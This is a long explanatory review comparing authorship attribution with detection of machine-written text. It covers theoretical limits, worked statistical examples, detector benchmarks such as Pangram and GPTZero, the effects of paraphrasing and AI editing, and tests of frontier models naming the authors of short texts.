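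A social-media account may well have hundreds of posts. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note that an investigator can also prompt a suspected bot for more, whereas a teacher with one essay can't get more samples of it. A longer essay partly makes up for this, but its sentences share a subject and a tone, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent samples provide less evidence, so more are needed. Schnell adds that extra text can't make the best possible classifier worse, but that the classifier's error isn't guaranteed to approach zero without further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ.

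All the texts must also come from the same source. If a student wrote nine essays and had a chatbot write the tenth, a test of all ten together would mostly measure the nine the student wrote.

In an experiment with a simple word-count classifier, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by testing texts in pairs instead of singly. An improvement fits the theory, but this one is suspiciously large. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the gain. In other tests, ready-made detectors improved from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts grew longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length.

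More text helps attribution in the same way, as it did in the 100,000-blog study. The reply therefore counters the claim that detection is impossible, but it doesn't show that detection is easier than attribution.

### "Human" is not one source

Both the bound and the reply treat human writing as a single known distribution. Ghosal and colleagues call this a "monolithic" picture that doesn't match reality. Garland replaces it with a separate distribution for each student and assumes the assessor doesn't know any of these distributions.

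If a student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the model's, a detector that catches 80% of the model's essays must also flag at least 75% of that student's honest ones, because the two rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. If 10% of students write this close to the model, the false positive rate for the whole school is at least 7.5%, or 750 wrong flags among 10,000 honest essays. If the school instead required that no student face more than a 1% risk of a false flag, the detector would catch at most 6% of machine-written essays.

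Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that close to a model. The formula includes only students whose writing is close to the model's, though Garland blames the problem on the diversity of students. A very diverse school where nobody wrote like the model would not face this limit.

Bevendorff and colleagues object that the distance in Sadasivan and colleagues' bound depends on which features of a text one measures, and that Sadasivan and colleagues don't specify the nature of the two distributions being compared. They also object that the bound doesn't account for differences between individual writers. The objection about features has some force in practice, because nobody can make a forecast from a distance they can't calculate for real texts. But the distance between whole texts is well defined, and measuring only some features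 can never make it larger. The objection about individuals matters more, because the average error rate can be low even if the detector flags some people almost every time.

They mainly argue that detection is a verification problem, which researchers mistakenly treat as attribution between two authors, "human" and "machine". They support this with the thought experiment about writers A and B, in which adding one misjudged writer to the training data doesn't keep the next from being misjudged. In their view, researchers do the same thing when they assemble ever larger collections of human and machine text. As the collections grow, the human texts in them become less alike while newer models write more like people, so the two become harder to separate.

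This argument is slightly overstated. A detector needs data from only enough writers that a new one will resemble some of them, just as a pollster needs to interview only a sample of voters. But a pollster can draw names at random from an electoral roll, while no comparable list exists of everything people write, and both people and models keep changing. A detector's false positive rate on student essays in one country may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on business emails in another.

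If detection is verification, the model is the sensible source to describe. Garland notes that a developer can query a model as often as necessary, which no analyst can do with Dana. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that an instructor give the essay question to a model many times, then check whether a student's essay falls among the answers. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) builds a detector on the same principle. Training pulls the embeddings of machine texts into a compact sphere. The detector treats anything outside the sphere as probably human, so it doesn't need a full description of human writing. Its users still need to know how many people's writing falls inside the sphere.

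### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the alternatives it is compared with. Suppose an analyst measures one feature of style, and authors' averages on it follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each author's texts vary around that author's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. A language model's texts vary around an average of 0.5, also with a standard deviation of 0.2.

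Two authors picked at random are 1.13 apart on average. If an analyst has to choose between two authors at that distance and puts the cut-off halfway between them, about 0.24% of their texts will be attributed to the wrong author. Some pairs are much closer, so the error rate averaged over all pairs is higher, at about 9%.

To detect the model, the analyst attributes to it any text that scores between 0.11 and 0.89, a range that includes 95% of the model's texts. The range also includes about 27% of human texts, because many authors' scores fall there. For an author whose average score is 0.5, it includes 95% of texts, as one would expect from Garland's reasoning.

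Suppose Dana's average is 0.5 and the analyst wants to check whether Dana wrote a text. The band is the same, and about 27% of other people's texts again fall within it. The calculation is the same whether the source at 0.5 is a person or a machine. The gap between 0.24% and 27% arises because the analyst must rule out one alternative author in the first case and everybody else in the second.

A band around a more unusual source, with an average of 2, would include only about 5% of human texts. It is therefore easier to verify that a text came from an unusual writer or model than from an ordinary one.

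An analyst with eight independent features can require a text to fall inside the band on all eight. The table assumes that the model, or Dana, averages 0.5 on each feature.

| | One feature | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two random authors: error rate | 9% | 0.0004% |
| Band around the model or Dana: false positive rate | 27% | 0.0026% |
| Band around the model or Dana: true positive rate | 95% | 66% |

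The false positive rate is 0.27 to the eighth power, or about 0.003%, and the true positive rate is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. Widening the bands until they again catch 95% of the source's texts raises the false positive rate to only about 0.03%. Human variety now helps the detector, because many people share one of the model's habits but very few share all eight. Detection can therefore be accurate even when the human class is broad.

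Real features are less helpful than independent ones because they are often correlated. For example, a formal writer tends to use both longer words and fewer contractions, so the second habit adds less information once the first is known.

The example also limits the reply about many texts. With 16 texts from one account, the analyst can average the scores and use a band a quarter as wide, which cuts the one-feature false positive rate from 27% to about 7%. The number of texts must quadruple to halve the rate, which is far slower than exponential improvement. This is because 16 posts by one unknown person are not 16 independent draws from human writing in general. If that person happens to write like the model, further posts only confirm the resemblance. The exponential rate applies to any writer who differs from the model, but there may always be somebody who differs very little.

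### Many models, new models and imitators

The argument so far assumes a single model with steady habits. Suppose instead there are 100 models, each with its own set of eight bands. At worst, their false positive rates add up to about 0.26%, which would be tolerable for some uses.

Variation among one model's texts can raise the false positive rate more. If different prompts tripled the spread of its texts, from 0.2 to 0.6, the bands would have to be three times as wide to catch as many of them. With eight features, the false positive rate would then rise from 0.0026% to about 5.5%. The same would happen if Dana wrote complaints, poems and legal briefs and the analyst needed one test for all three.

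If similar training gives the models similar styles, as Pangram argues, their bands overlap and each added model makes detection harder by a smaller amount. Bevendorff and colleagues acknowledge that future models might settle into a recognisable "mean style", a sort of average of all human styles that no person uses. They consider it more likely that models will become more varied and better at imitating existing human styles. A mean style would do little to hide a model, because hardly anybody is average in everything. A model that scored exactly 0 on all eight features would share its bands with only about 0.006% of human texts.

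A model the detector has never seen is a more immediate problem. If its texts average −0.5, a detector that uses a band around 0.5 flags only about 0.1% of them as machine-written, compared with 27% of human texts.

Bevendorff and colleagues found something similar in real texts. They trained each detector to tell human news articles from those of one model family, using the frequencies of 800 words. On new articles from the same collection, each detector missed at most 7% of the texts by the family it was trained on. They then tested the detectors on texts from other collections. For OpenAI's o1, the detector trained on o1 had an AUROC of 0.87, while the seven trained on other families had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.61. Five of those seven were below 0.5, which means they tended to rate o1's texts as more human than people's.

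Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, also failed on o1. Its false positive rate stayed near zero in all the collections, but it missed all of o1's texts at both of its standard thresholds. At a threshold that caught every machine text, it flagged 40% of human texts. The researchers suggest that one could regard Binoculars as a good verifier of Falcon, the model family it uses for its measurements, that was used for the wrong task.

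The detectors that weren't trained on o1 seem to have missed it because its writing was unfamiliar, which developers can correct by retraining, and not because its writing overlapped with people's, which they can't. Another measurement from the same study supports this. On a scale of vocabulary variety, human news articles averaged 106, while those by two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, averaged 81 and 90. The articles by o1 averaged 175. A detector that had learned to associate machines with a limited vocabulary would therefore have classed o1 as human. This is only a plausible explanation, since the detectors used word frequencies and not this scale, but it fits the ease with which a detector trained on o1 recognised it.

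The researchers also applied unmasking, which removes the most useful features step by step, to pairs of articles. Articles by o1 were more alike than articles by two different people usually are, and they differed from human articles about as much as human articles differ from each other. By this test, o1 resembled one more author, although Bevendorff and colleagues don't think this is enough to show that it had a style of its own. They conclude that as models improve, detecting them will become more like ordinary authorship analysis, but not necessarily impossible. The o1 results are for simple or older detectors, and current commercial ones do considerably better.

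Imitation causes a different kind of error. If a model matched Dana's average and spread on every feature, the distance between their writing on those features would be zero. An attribution method would classify the model's text as Dana's, and a detector would classify it as human. A better algorithm using the same features couldn't correct either mistake.

Small errors in an imitation become easier to detect as more features are measured. Suppose the model misses each of Dana's averages by 0.2, which is also how much Dana's own texts typically vary. The best possible test for distinguishing the two would be wrong 31% of the time with one feature, about 8% with eight, and about 0.2% with 32. This may partly explain why verification methods still worked against the impersonations described earlier. But that test needs samples of both Dana's writing and the imitation. A general detector has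 neither, and a model that could imitate thousands of different people would spread its texts over much of the range of human writing. Watermarks avoid this difficulty because their detectors test for a planted pattern that human text should match only by chance, whatever its style.

### Counting in bits

According to one simple argument, detection must be easier than attribution because it requires less information. Naming one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, while deciding between human and machine at even odds takes one. Even choosing among five employees takes 2.3 bits.

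This counts how much information each answer requires, but a text may provide more information about one question than the other. In the worked example, a single feature gives about 2.4 bits on which author wrote a text and about half a bit on whether a person or the model did. The half bit is half of what detection needs, while the 2.4 bits are only 7% of what it takes to name one person out of eight billion. An analyst would need at least 14 such features to name somebody, and real features, such as the choice between "since" and "because", provide much less information.

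The eight-feature test leads to the same conclusion. If it were applied to one text from each of eight billion people, a false positive rate of 0.0026% would produce about 200,000 false matches to Dana. Such a test could be excellent at choosing among five employees and still be useless for finding an unknown author. Outside information reduces the number of bits the style must provide. Knowing that the author works in Dana's office may supply nearly all the bits needed to identify the author.

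### Which premises hold

The argument assumes that a person writes consistently, which is true when one writer's texts vary little compared with the differences between writers. This is often the case within one genre and period, but much less often across genres. A model with a fixed prompt may be even more consistent, so consistency doesn't make people in general easier to identify than models.

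The premise that people write differently has to hold for the actual candidates. It is clearly true on average, but an analyst choosing between writers as alike as the Brontë sisters can't rely on the average. With five candidates, the analyst can test the premise beforehand by checking whether the method separates their known texts.

Human text certainly comes from a mixture of many sources. Machine text does too, although shared training may make that mixture narrower than the argument assumes. Being mixtures makes the two classes hard to separate only if they overlap on the features that the detector uses, and the o1 results show that a detector can fail even without much overlap.

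The conclusion therefore holds when attribution means choosing from a short, complete list of people with good reference samples, and the detector must handle any writer and any model. If the task is instead to verify one person against everybody else, and the detector targets one known model, the worked example gives no reason to think attribution is easier. The model may even be easier to identify, because a developer can generate another 10,000 samples from it.

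## How machine text is detected, and what counts as machine text

Detectors of machine text fall into two groups. Likelihood methods run the disputed text through a language model and measure how predictable its words are. Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human and machine text from large collections of both. In recent tests, the best classifiers have been far more accurate than likelihood methods.

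### Measuring predictability

A model mostly produces tokens to which it assigns a high probability. People more often choose words to which the model would assign a low probability. *DetectGPT* (2023) describes the most common early method, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and compares the average with a threshold. The table applies this method, with invented probabilities, to two complaints that begin "The meeting was".

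| Continuation | Token probabilities | Average log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled because of snow" | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | −1.45 | 4.3 |
| "a total swamp again" | 0.1, 0.02, 0.001, 0.01 | −4.43 | 84 |

Perplexity expresses the same average in another form. A perplexity of 84 means the words were about as hard to predict as random draws from 84 equally likely options. By this measure the first complaint looks machine-written, although many people have written sentences like it. Real detectors average over many more words, but human prose on a familiar subject can still be very predictable.

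DetectGPT tries to correct for this by comparing a passage with altered versions of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) summarises the procedure in three steps:

1. Use a second model to make slight rewrites of the passage.
2. Calculate the log probability of the passage and of each rewrite.
3. Flag the passage if it scores clearly higher than its rewrites.

Machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probabilities, so most changes make it less probable. Suppose rewrites of the snow sentence average −2.1, against −1.45 for the original, while rewrites of the swamp sentence average −4.4, almost the same as the original. DetectGPT would flag only the snow sentence. On news articles by several models, its AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than that of the best earlier method of this kind. But it uses probabilities from the model that may have written the text, and an investigator often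 doesn't have them.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) removed that requirement by using two other models. One measures the text's log perplexity, which is then divided by the log cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising the second model's predictions for the same text are to the first model. The division helps when an odd prompt leads to odd words. Suppose a chatbot writes a complaint in the voice of a pirate, with a log perplexity of 3.0, and Dana writes an ordinary complaint that scores 2.6. On perplexity alone, the chatbot's complaint looks more human. But if the log cross-perplexities are 3.6 and 2.4, the ratios are 0.83 for the chatbot and 1.08 for Dana, and the lower ratio correctly identifies the machine text.

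The detector Binoculars caught over 90% of texts by ChatGPT and other models at a false positive rate of 0.01%, according to its developers' results, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation. Later models such as o1 were harder to detect. Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, explains in The Scientist that many such detectors rely on assumptions about how particular models write. Those assumptions fail when companies keep their models private or update them often.

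### Learning from paired texts

A trained classifier can detect machine text using the same features an analyst would use to choose between Dana and Lee. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees on counts of words, grammatical patterns and punctuation from ten-sentence passages. The trees distinguished Wikipedia entries from GPT-4's versions with up to 98% accuracy, partly because the models' grammar was more uniform. These results cover only one kind of text and older models.

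Commercial detectors mostly let a neural network find the features. Outside researchers have tested Pangram's detector the most, and *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company trained an early version. For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror" with the same subject and length. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant review, where the prompt asks for a review of the same business with the same star rating and number of words. For a student essay, a model first suggests a title and then writes a new essay under it. Without such pairs, the network might learn that restaurant reviews are human and essays are machine-written, which is the same mistake as recognising Dana by the subject of parking.

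Most pairs are so easy that the network soon stops learning from them. The developers therefore look for human texts that it gets wrong, a technique called hard negative mining:

1. Train a first classifier on a modest set of pairs.
2. Run it on a very large pool of human texts.
3. Collect the human texts that it wrongly flags.
4. Generate a mirror for each, add both to the training set, and train again.

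If the first classifier wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, then 10,000 extra human texts chosen at random would contain only about ten of its mistakes, while a search through ten million would find about 10,000. Training on the mistakes found this way focuses each round on the people who write most like a model. The mirrors, which are machine-written counterparts of these texts, keep the classifier from simply learning to call all stiff legal prose human, because it would then get the legal mirrors wrong.

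Bevendorff and colleagues said that nobody can repeat this kind of correction forever, but the false positive rate can still become very small if each round leaves fewer writers misjudged.

### How well detectors do

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. The passages were news articles, blog posts, extracts from novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching version of every passage. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 for each detector, with ranges across the four models.

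| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2's output and flagged almost everything, so its few misses are not evidence of accuracy. OriginalityAI did much better, missing at most about 5% of machine-written passages when Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each genre. However, they chose those thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, which overstates every detector's accuracy. The thresholds also varied widely. Pangram's best threshold was 1.0 for novels and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, so the same score can lead to different verdicts in different genres.

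On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was mostly zero but reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It also missed more of the short news items generated by two of the models. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short to score.

People who often use language models for writing can detect machine text as well as the best software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. Each machine article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used the models for writing caught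 93% and wrongly flagged 4%, without any training or feedback.

Those five then judged four more batches, making 300 articles in all, half of them machine-written. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. The table gives the share of machine articles caught in each batch of 30.

| Machine articles | Majority of five readers | Pangram | GPTZero | Binoculars, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
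| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| o1-pro, told to write like a human | 100% | 90% | 47% | 0% |

The vote did much better than the individual readers. One reader caught 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, after relying too heavily on informal language as a sign of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Voting helps because the readers made different mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 6% of human articles, independently of the others, three or more would wrongly flag the same article only about 0.2% of the time. But readers rely on some of the same clues, such as "crucial" and "testament", so their errors won't be fully independent.

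Trained classifiers still detect text from newer models, at least when users give the models ordinary prompts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers and three of that year's leading models. Of the 297 passages that the models wrote from basic prompts, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

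*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34% for the latest version of Pangram. It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, probably measured on different texts, because a single score with those error rates would have an AUROC above 0.996.

These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have since found similarly few false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when its researchers expected no machine text. Pangram flagged two, or about 0.01%. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they rule out anything near 1% for pages of this kind.

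Detectors make more errors on other kinds of text, mostly by missing machine writing. In the same study, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of non-English machine texts. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. Adjusting the detector's threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to about 66%.

The evidence on second-language writers is thinner. False positives on their writing were an early concern, and *Humanly* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues titled *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The concern makes sense for likelihood methods, since a smaller vocabulary makes prose more predictable. Pangram Labs (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) mentions a study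 in Brussels in which Pangram flagged none of 40 papers by second-language writers, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 7% would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none. Pangram Labs also observed slightly more false positives on human writing that had been through Google Translate, which many second-language writers use.

### Rewriting and imitation

Users can make machine text harder to detect by having software rewrite it or by asking a model to imitate a particular writer. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine passages through a commercial "humanizer", which rewrites text to avoid detection. The detector GPTZero then missed around half or more of them in most genres, and OriginalityAI missed up to 21% of the shorter passages. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

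When Epoch AI had language models copy the style of individual authors, detectors failed to flag some of the passages as machine-written. Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29%.

Kharisma also describes a study in which text from a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) passed as human, but text from the instruction-trained version of the same model did not. If this holds generally, current detectors recognise the style of chatbots more than machine writing in general. That would explain how they can work on many models at once, and would support Pangram's argument that "machine" is a narrower class than it sounds.

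### What a flag is worth

Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, and 500 of them (5%) are machine-written. Its detector catches 95% of those. The table shows how many of the flagged essays were written by humans at two false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 475 | about 1 | 0.2% |

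With a false positive rate of 1%, one flagged student in six is innocent, compared with one in 500 at a rate of 0.01%. If only 0.5% of the essays were machine-written, 68% of flagged students would be innocent at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. A school with very little cheating therefore needs a detector with a much lower false positive rate than a school with a lot.

The lower rate is close to the one researchers measured for Pangram 4 on web pages, and the higher one is slightly worse than GPTZero's in Jabarian and Imas's test. The five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles on average. At that rate, a reader working alone would flag about 530 honest essays, more than the number of machine-written ones.

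Even a false positive rate of 0.01% adds up over repeated checks. An academic whom Kharisma quotes estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a degree. If a school checked them all, between 5% and 10% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once. This assumes the errors fall at random. If they fall mainly on students who write like a chatbot, fewer students would be flagged, but each would be flagged repeatedly.

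### Whose words and whose ideas

These calculations assume that every essay is simply human or machine-written. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The editor of the opinion pages defended the article on the ground that it expressed Druckenmiller's own argument. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, use this dispute to separate the source of a text's words from the source of its ideas. That gives four cases:

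| | A person's words | A model's words |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's ideas** | Dana writes the complaint unaided | Dana lists the grievances and a chatbot writes them up |
| **A model's ideas** | A chatbot suggests grievances and Dana writes them up | A chatbot does everything |

Ordinary detectors respond to the words, so they should classify both cases in the left column as human and both in the right column as machine. The detector IdeaLens tries to classify the rows instead. It first uses a language model to reduce a document to an outline that lists what each part does and briefly what it contains. The researchers trained it on outlines of a million web documents, which they had paraphrased to remove the original wording. No large dataset labels documents by whose ideas they contain, so the researchers used Pangram's classifications of the words as labels, assuming that words and ideas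 usually share a source. They also trained a control, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels.

To test IdeaLens on documents with a person's ideas and a model's words, researchers had models write from increasingly detailed plans taken from human documents. When the prompt gave only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the results as machine ideas. When the prompt contained a full outline, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. With plans taken from machine-written documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

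For the reverse case, 17 computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%, possibly because some kept character names that chatbots favour, such as "Mara". Most of the stories IdeaLens missed were fantasy or speculative fiction, in which the writers had added their own events or details.

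Both tests are probably easier than detection in practice. The plans were outlines of the kind IdeaLens extracts, so a model or person who followed one closely would reproduce almost exactly what the detector uses. If someone gives a chatbot three rough notes and leaves the other ideas to the model, neither label is correct. IdeaLens also detected only 51–79% of stories by four newer models, compared with 97% for older ones.

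IdeaLens classified the ideas in Druckenmiller's article as machine-generated, with a score of 98.3% against a threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this classification is a prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the article. A record of the conversation with the chatbot would be much better evidence.

The results show that machine writing is recognisable by its content as well as its style. Using outlines alone, IdeaLens detected 91.1% of machine texts among documents with a single source, at a false positive rate of 0.6%. The machine outlines more often contained details that would fit any similar subject, such as a loudspeaker's "premium audio fidelity". The human outlines more often mentioned drawbacks and relevant facts, such as a camera's battery hatch being inaccessible on a tripod. Stylometrists try to remove such content, but here it seems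 to separate the two classes across many topics.

### Lightly edited text

If Dana writes a complaint and a chatbot corrects the grammar, the ideas and most of the words are still Dana's. Detectors and benchmarks label such text differently. Version 3.3 of Pangram's detector scores text from 0 to 1 and labels it human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted from there to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted from 0.5 to 0.75, and AI at 0.75 or above. EditLens, an open detector built on the same technology, has three zones, with boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63.

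Researchers then have to decide how to count middle labels such as "mixed" in a yes-or-no test. *SnapJudge* counts "mixed" as AI. Epoch AI counts it as a miss when the passage is wholly machine-written, and would have counted it as an error on a human passage. If Epoch AI had counted "mixed" as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would have been 6.1% instead of 10.1%.

The choice of what counts as machine text matters most for human writing with small corrections. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of one set of student essays that a language model had lightly corrected. According to Kharisma, Pangram's figure for AI-polished student writing is 0.01%. The two figures come from different essays and editing tools, but much of the gap is probably due to how the labels were counted. Rajendhran and colleagues reduced Pangram's three labels to two, while the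 company counted only texts that its detector labeled fully AI. A school that forbids all AI help would need to interpret the same output differently from one that permits grammar correction.

Different kinds of machine involvement can also produce the same score. Kharisma explains that Pangram 4 adds the probability that a text is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean that the text is certainly assisted, or that it is equally likely to be fully human or fully machine-written. *MixDetect* (2026) instead estimates editing word by word, then multiplies the share of the text affected by the intensity of the changes. Dana's complaint would score 0.18 whether a chatbot heavily rewrote a fifth of it (0.2 × 0.9) or lightly edited nine-tenths of it (0.9 × 0.2), but the word-level results would differ.

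AI editing is harder to recognise than full generation because it leaves less of a common style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that 14 standard measures of style missed some clues that a neural detector can use. For instance, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was about 21 times as frequent. A few such words may reveal that a chatbot edited the complaint, even though most of Dana's writing habits remain.

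### Ghost-writers and human editors

Attribution has always had a similar problem. If an assistant writes a speech from a politician's notes, stylometry should identify the assistant, although most people would call it the politician's speech. That result would be correct about the source of the words, as Pangram's may have been for Druckenmiller's article. Whether the politician counts as the author depends on why someone is asking, so measuring style can't settle it.

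Human collaboration, however, complicates only attribution. If Lee heavily edits Dana's complaint, a machine-text detector can correctly label the result human without identifying who wrote each sentence. *MixDetect*'s scores hardly changed when one person edited another's writing. But an analyst choosing between Dana and Lee has no clear answer, because attribution has clear labels only when one person wrote alone.

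An analyst who suspects a human ghost-writer can add that person to the list of candidate authors and collect samples of their work. The analyst could add a chatbot too, but it may have edited the work of every other candidate, including their reference samples.

### A narrower range of styles

When many people use similar editors, their writing may become more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that the variance in writing complexity fell among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. The variance among the abstracts was already falling before then, and among the news articles the amount of AI use was not significantly linked to later changes in variance.

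Their experiment gives better evidence of a cause. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning changed little, but the variance in complexity mostly fell, with significant reductions of between 21% and 50%. Not every edit reduced it. For example, Llama 3's grammar corrections made the abstracts slightly more varied. All three models are now old, so current ones may have a larger or smaller effect.

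Rewriting also made the writers' age, gender, politics and personality harder to predict for programs trained on original texts. On the F1 scale, where higher is better, the score for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, compared with 0.495 for random guessing. The score for age fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 for guessing. The programs also attributed the rewritten texts more often to older people, men and Democrats. Programs trained on edited writing might recover some of the loss.

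The worked example from the previous section can illustrate how AI editing could affect both attribution and detection. Suppose editing moves every author's average 30% of the way towards the model's, which halves the variance between authors, but leaves the variation among each author's own texts unchanged.

| | No editing | Everyone edits with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two random authors, one feature: error rate | 9% | 12% |
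| The same with eight features | 0.0004% | 0.006% |
| People's texts inside the model's band, one feature | 27% | 37% |
| The same with eight features | 0.0026% | 0.034% |

With eight features, both error rates rise about thirteenfold, because the authors are closer to each other, which makes attribution harder, and all closer to the model, which makes detection harder. The extra texts flagged as machine-written are errors only if AI-edited text counts as human.

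Editing would harm attribution less if it also made each person's writing more consistent. If variation within and between authors shrank in the same proportion, an analyst with edited reference samples could tell the authors apart as well as before. Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts vary between people, but not how much one person's texts vary, so their results don't show whether variation within authors shrinks too.

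A greater danger for attribution is that the chatbot has edited the disputed text but not the reference samples. Suppose Dana's average on one feature is −1 and Lee's is −0.4, so the analyst puts the cut-off at −0.7. About 7% of Dana's unedited texts would be wrongly attributed to Lee. If the chatbot's average is 0.5 and its editing moves Dana's average 30% of the way there, to −0.55, that share would rise to about 77%. The analyst could correct this with samples that Dana had edited using the same chatbot, but would have to know that Dana used one.

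## One test of both tasks: frontier models asked who wrote a text

Frontier models, the most capable language models of their time, can now attempt both attribution and machine-text detection given only the disputed text. Researchers can therefore test the same model on both tasks and compare the results.

### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished draft discussing a Ukrainian television series into Claude Opus 4.7, a new model from Anthropic, and asked who had written them. Claude named Piper. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper reported the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

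The draft was plainly the start of a political column, which limits the number of likely writers, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also named her from the film review and the college essay. A week before, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to somebody else.

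A chatbot may already have information about the person asking, so Piper turned off its memory and used a private chat. Piper also got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use. When one reader tried to repeat the test, Claude at first kept suggesting other writers. The reader noticed that most of them appeared in a list of writers in the account's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

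Other people tried the test on their own writing, with mixed results. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised one blogger from three short unpublished passages, but none recognised the same blogger's college application drafts from 2003. Claude reliably named a much less prolific writer from two new paragraphs about a martial art. Another person, who had four successes and four failures, thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style. Claude also failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, although it sometimes guessed a mutual friend, and its wrong guesses for one of them included Piper.

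That mistake is relevant to another reader's objection that Claude may name Piper because she is known for playing this guessing game with chatbots. Ruling this out would require counting how often Claude names Piper for texts she didn't write. Piper reports mostly correct guesses, so her test shows that a model can name a writer from one short text, but not how often it would be right.

### How a language model learns individual styles

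Developers train a language model to predict the next token. *Truesight*, an online essay that predates Piper's test, argues that the best clue to the next token is who is writing, and that a model therefore learns to recognise kinds of writers as a side effect.

Suppose a model's training data includes posts by two bloggers. One writes "since" 80% of the time and "because" 20%, and the other does the reverse. If the model can't identify the blogger, its best prediction is 50% for each word, which gives a prediction loss of one bit per choice. If it has identified the blogger from earlier sentences, it can predict 80% and 20%, and the average loss falls to 0.72 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so it favours whatever helps the model identify the writer.

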